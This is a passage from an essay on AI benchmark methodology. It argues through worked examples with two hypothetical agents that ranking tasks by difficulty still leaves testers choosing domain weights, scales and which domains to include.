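| Rated demands | 3 for logic, 0 for modelling minds | 1 for logic, 3 for modelling minds | Unclear until someone combines the two ratings |
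| Complexity of the solution, on a bare computer | Low, since one template covers every number | Very high, since the program has to include a lot about people | Judgement |

The last row would change with a different reference machine. A language model already contains much of what people know about each other, so it might need no hint to make the social judgement.

Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "hard". Hernández-Orallo distinguishes the difficulty of acquiring a procedure from the difficulty of applying it. Learning addition from examples may be hard, but for someone who can already add, only the difficulty of the particular sum matters, such as whether 234 + 998 is harder than 3 + 2. People get their social skills from evolution and childhood, so an adult only has to apply them. The social judgement therefore looks easy when measured by human working time,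 but hard when measured by solution complexity, which includes the search for a procedure. Both measures can be right because they capture different kinds of difficulty, but a tester has to choose one before "equally hard" has a definite meaning.

A defender could reply that the same domains may be hard for all the agents we want to compare, even if nobody can say why. *NatureBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can match the best results published in *Nature* and related journals, provides some support. Across six scientific domains, the ten agents' consensus success rate ranged from 60% in relational reasoning to 18% in biomedical modelling. Each agent's results had a rank correlation of at least 0.71 with the consensus order of the domains.

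But these ten agents are all of the same kind, and they all work on scientific problems with code. The standard for success also differs between domains, so a domain can look hard just because its published results are very good. The agreement might not extend to social judgements or to other kinds of test-taker. Abstract puzzles and graduate-level science questions, for example, rank differently in difficulty for people and for AI models.

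Putting difficulties on one scale takes some care even within a single kind of work. *DARE* (2026) estimates how hard software repairs are for AI agents. On one benchmark of 500 repairs, the order of difficulty was very similar for earlier and later agents (correlation 0.921). But different agents took different benchmarks, and a repair that half of the agents fail may be relatively easy in one benchmark and relatively hard in another. *DARE* therefore aligns the scales using two anchor agents, which have attempted all the benchmarks.

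This method is riskier across domains because anchors can be stronger in some domains than in others. Suppose an anchor solves 80% of a set of mathematics items and 50% of a set of social items, with all items within each set equally hard. In the Rasch model, the mathematics items are then 1.39 units easier than the social ones. If a different anchor had the opposite results, the mathematics items would be 1.39 units harder. Switching anchors would therefore move mathematics by almost 2.8 units relative to social tasks, a factor of 16 in the odds of success.

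Some testers don't try to compare difficulty across domains. *SO-Arena* (2026) has difficulty tiers in nine of its 11 domains, but it defines them separately within each domain and doesn't calibrate them against each other, so a model that reaches the top tier in one domain and the middle tier in another isn't necessarily better at the first.

### The mix of domains can still decide the winner

Suppose someone has solved this problem, so that a mathematics task and a social task of difficulty 6 really are equally hard. Agent X solves every mathematics task up to difficulty 8 and every social task up to 4. Agent Y solves mathematics up to 5 and social tasks up to 7. Neither solves anything beyond its limits. Their capabilities, the areas under their characteristic curves, depend on how many of the tasks at each difficulty are mathematics:

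| Share of mathematics at every difficulty | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 6.8 |

With 90% mathematics, for example, X solves everything up to difficulty 4 and 90% of the tasks from 4 to 8, so its capability is 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6. In general, if m is the share of mathematics,

capability = m × (limit in mathematics) + (1 − m) × (limit in social tasks).

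This is a weighted average of two domain scores, and m is a domain weight. The domain scores are limits on a difficulty scale instead of percentages, but someone still has to choose m. The formula also works for agents without sharp limits if one replaces each limit with the area under the agent's curve in that domain.

Using a reliability threshold doesn't remove the need for domain weights. With a threshold of 50%, X passes up to difficulty 8 and Y up to 5 when mathematics makes up 90% of the tasks. When it makes up 10%, X passes up to 4 and Y up to 7. Item response models have domain weights too, since an item's influence depends partly on how many similar items are in the test. METR's weights for task families involve the same kind of choice.

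Ordering by difficulty can even make the choice more complicated, because the mix may vary from level to level. Suppose both of these tests have equal numbers of tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10:

| Share of mathematics | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% up to difficulty 5, 90% above it | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| 90% up to difficulty 5, 10% above it | 5.2 | 6.8 |

The winner changes even though mathematics makes up half of each test. A domain sum needs one weight for each domain, while a difficulty-based score needs a weight for each domain at every difficulty level. This could easily matter in practice, because extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers are probably easier to write than equally hard social questions. The top levels of a test may therefore be mostly mathematics unless the testers prevent it.

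### When the mix makes no difference

A fully general agent has the same difficulty limit in every domain. If X could solve everything up to difficulty 8 in both domains and Y everything up to 5, X would lead by 8 to 5 with any mix of domains. A domain average couldn't put Y ahead either, whatever positive weights it used. Difficulty ordering therefore lets testers avoid choosing domain weights for fully general agents, but those weights couldn't change the ranking anyway. Testers still have to choose weights for agents like the original X and Y, whose ranking depends on them.

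The best reply is that real AI systems are more like the general agents than like X and Y. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation between language models on ten benchmarks. The benchmarks included science, coding, mathematics and following instructions, and each loaded at least 0.77 on the factor. If models that are good at one thing are usually good at everything else, the mix should rarely change the winner.

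We can estimate how rarely. Loadings of this size imply a correlation of about 0.75 between two typical benchmarks. Suppose agents' limits in two domains follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation r. The mix can change which of two agents wins only if each agent leads in one domain. For two agents chosen at random, the chance of this is

arccos(r) / π,

with the angle in radians.

| Correlation between the domains | Share of pairs in which the mix could change the winner |
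|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |

So even with a factor this strong, the mix could change the winner in almost a quarter of comparisons. The mix probably matters more for the comparisons people care about most, between leading models released at about the same time. Two unrelated skills can have a correlation of 0.9 across all models just because both improve every year. The mix could then change the winner in only 14% of all pairs, but in half of the pairs released in the same month.

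The evidence for a single factor is also mixed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies. One found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, with comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The other found one general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation in benchmark results. Krakauer found that the main component's share of the variation on five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77% by 2024. These results are all compatible with a strong general tendency, but none shows that the mix of domains is irrelevant.

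### How much should each level count?

With an even mix, X and Y tie at 6, but only on this scale. Squaring every difficulty puts X ahead by 40 to 37, while taking square roots puts Y ahead by 2.44 to 2.41. Both changes keep the tasks in the same order, so the order alone isn't enough to determine how much each level should count.

Changing the scale in one domain has the same effect as changing that domain's weight. Suppose we multiply the difficulty of every social task by c. With an even mix, X scores (8 + 4c)/2 and Y scores (5 + 7c)/2, so X leads if c is below 1 and Y leads if it is above 1. Testers who calibrate the scale by deciding how many units of social difficulty equal one unit of mathematical difficulty are therefore also choosing a domain weight, and that choice may determine which system scores higher.

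Hernández-Orallo suggests giving equal steps of difficulty equal weight, so that an agent that can do everything up to 2h scores twice as much as one that can do everything up to h. This is a reasonable default if there is good reason to treat the steps as equal. But he says that whether to care more about failures on easy tasks or successes on hard ones depends on the evaluator's interests. In his note, one agent can lead on difficulties from 1 to 10 and another can lead once the test extends to 20.

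The scale also contains no information about what the agent is for. If almost all the questions at a help desk are easy, its manager should care far more about level 2 than level 9. Someone who wants to know whether AI can solve open problems in mathematics should care about level 9.

### Four ways to set the mix or avoid it

Defenders could try to rescue the argument with a rule that sets the mix automatically, makes it irrelevant, or at least makes its effects visible. Here is how four such proposals would score X and Y:

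| Proposal | Agent X | Agent Y | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal distribution, on a machine where mathematics tasks have shorter programs | 7.8 | 5.1 | The machine |
| Universal distribution, on a machine where social tasks have shorter programs | 4.2 | 6.9 | The machine |
| Success on every task at a level | 4 | 5 | Which domains to include |
| Generality beside capability, with an even mix | 6, with a spread of 2 | 6, with a spread of 1 | The mix |
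| A stated use with 80% mathematics | 7.2 | 5.4 | The use |

At each difficulty, testers could weight tasks by a universal distribution, as Legg and Hutter do, so that tasks with shorter programs count for more. The choice of machine would then set the domain weights indirectly. If a test has equal numbers of mathematics and social tasks, and the machine makes the mathematics programs 4 bits shorter, each mathematics task counts 16 times as much as a social one, and mathematics gets 94% of the weight.

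Applying the distribution separately at each difficulty does solve a different problem. Some tasks have short programs but are useless for testing, because every agent succeeds whatever it does or no agent can ever succeed. Hernández-Orallo points out that such tasks have either very low or infinite difficulty. They therefore can't dominate the middle of the scale, though they might dominate the test if testers sampled from all tasks at once.

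C-test ONE chooses its content in a more practical way. Gemini, which writes the items, also generates a list of themes, such as chess openings and the Beaufort scale of wind strength, and avoids repeating earlier ones. Hernández-Orallo could have supplied the themes himself, but he used Gemini's for this version. The difficulty of each item has a theoretical basis, but the mix of themes depends on Gemini's output.

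**If the rule requires success on every task**, X scores 4 and Y scores 5, whatever the mix of tasks, as long as both domains are in the test. If the testers left out social tasks, the scores would be 8 and 5. If they kept social tasks and added music, in which X could solve tasks up to difficulty 6 and Y only up to 2, the scores would be 4 and 2. So the rule removes the choice of how much each domain counts, but makes the choice of which domains to include much more important.

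The rule also assumes that strength in one domain never makes up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls this the question of compensability and argues that the answer depends on what the score is for. A legal assistant's skill with numbers doesn't make up for citing a case that nobody can find, but it would be odd to give an excellent legal assistant a low score because it can't read music. Reynolds states that deciding which failures are unacceptable is a value judgement.

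**Generality beside capability.** With an even mix, X and Y have the same capability, but X's spread is twice as large, so its lower generality shows that its results are less even. For an agent with sharp limits in two domains,

spread = (difference between its limits) × √(m(1 − m)).

If the spread is zero and both domains are in the test, the agent has the same limit in both, so the mix can't affect its score. A low spread is therefore evidence that domain weights don't matter much for that agent. But the spread also depends on the mix, so a specialist can appear general if the test covers only its specialty. With 90% mathematics, X's spread falls from 2 to 1.2, and with only mathematics it falls to zero.

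**A stated use.** Testers could also sample tasks from records of the work they want the agent to do. This seems to me the best of the four proposals for anyone with a particular use in mind. Testers would still have to make a choice, because, as Burden notes, a distribution of tasks can reflect either how often they occur or how important they are. Emergencies may make up 1% of the calls to a medical helpline, but most people would want them to count for more than 1% of the agent's score.

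Reynolds gives a hypothetical example of a law firm that wants to use an AI system to draft research memos. The firm samples 200 past requests about termination clauses in employment contracts and 200 about how much notice a dismissed employee should get. After lawyers review every draft, 1 of the 200 memos about termination clauses still has a serious defect, compared with 18 of the 200 about notice. Because the firm wants to be confident that the defect rate is below 3%, it can approve the system for requests about termination clauses but not for those about notice.

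Suppose nine in ten of the firm's actual requests were about termination clauses. The expected defect rate over all requests would be

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.35%.

This is well below 3%, and the weights are right, since they match the firm's real work. But a firm that looked only at the average could approve the system for requests about notice, where 9% of its memos were defective. Even when the weights come from real data, someone has to decide whether good results in one domain may compensate for bad results in another.

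For a claim about general ability, there is no single use to sample from. Reynolds argues that adding domains doesn't solve this, because a system could succeed in law, mathematics and coding either through general ability or through a collection of narrower skills that would fail elsewhere. The same problem arises within a domain. Burden points out that the original version of HELM, a large collection of tests for language models, tested sentiment recognition only on English film reviews. Ordering those reviews by difficulty wouldn't show how well a model recognises anger in customers' emails.

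### What ordering by difficulty gains over domain sums

Domain sums depend on two choices that are easy to confuse: how much each domain counts, and how hard its items are. Ordering by difficulty largely removes the effect of the second choice. Suppose testers give mathematics and social tasks equal weight, and spread the items in each domain evenly over some range of difficulty:

| Mathematics items | Social items | X's domain average | Y's domain average |
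|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | 50% | 87.5% |
| From 4 to 8 | From 0 to 4 | 100% | 62.5% |

The domain weights are the same in both rows, but the winner changes because the testers chose easier items in one domain and harder items in the other. If they instead use the items to estimate each agent's limits, and the test covers a wide enough range, X and Y tie at 6 regardless of how many easy or hard items each domain has. This is a substantial improvement because few people who write benchmarks in different subjects coordinate on difficulty.

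It also makes the domain scores easier to interpret. Reynolds points out that putting a legal score and a quantitative score on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make a gain of 0.05 mean the same in both, and that equal weights don't fix this. Hernández-Orallo likewise argues that adding up results on different tasks makes sense only if the tasks have similar difficulty. On a common difficulty scale, equal gains would mean the same thing in both domains, provided that someone could justify the scale. We would still have to decide whether a gain in one domain should offset a loss in the other.

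Testers can get much of this benefit without a common scale. They can order the tasks by difficulty within each domain and report X's limits as 8 in mathematics and 4 in social tasks, and Y's as 5 and 7. If the order within each domain is sound, these limits show that X is better at mathematics and Y is better at social tasks. Someone whose work is two-thirds mathematics could also calculate weighted averages of 6.7 for X and 5.7 for Y, but only by assuming that a unit of difficulty is worth the same in both domains.
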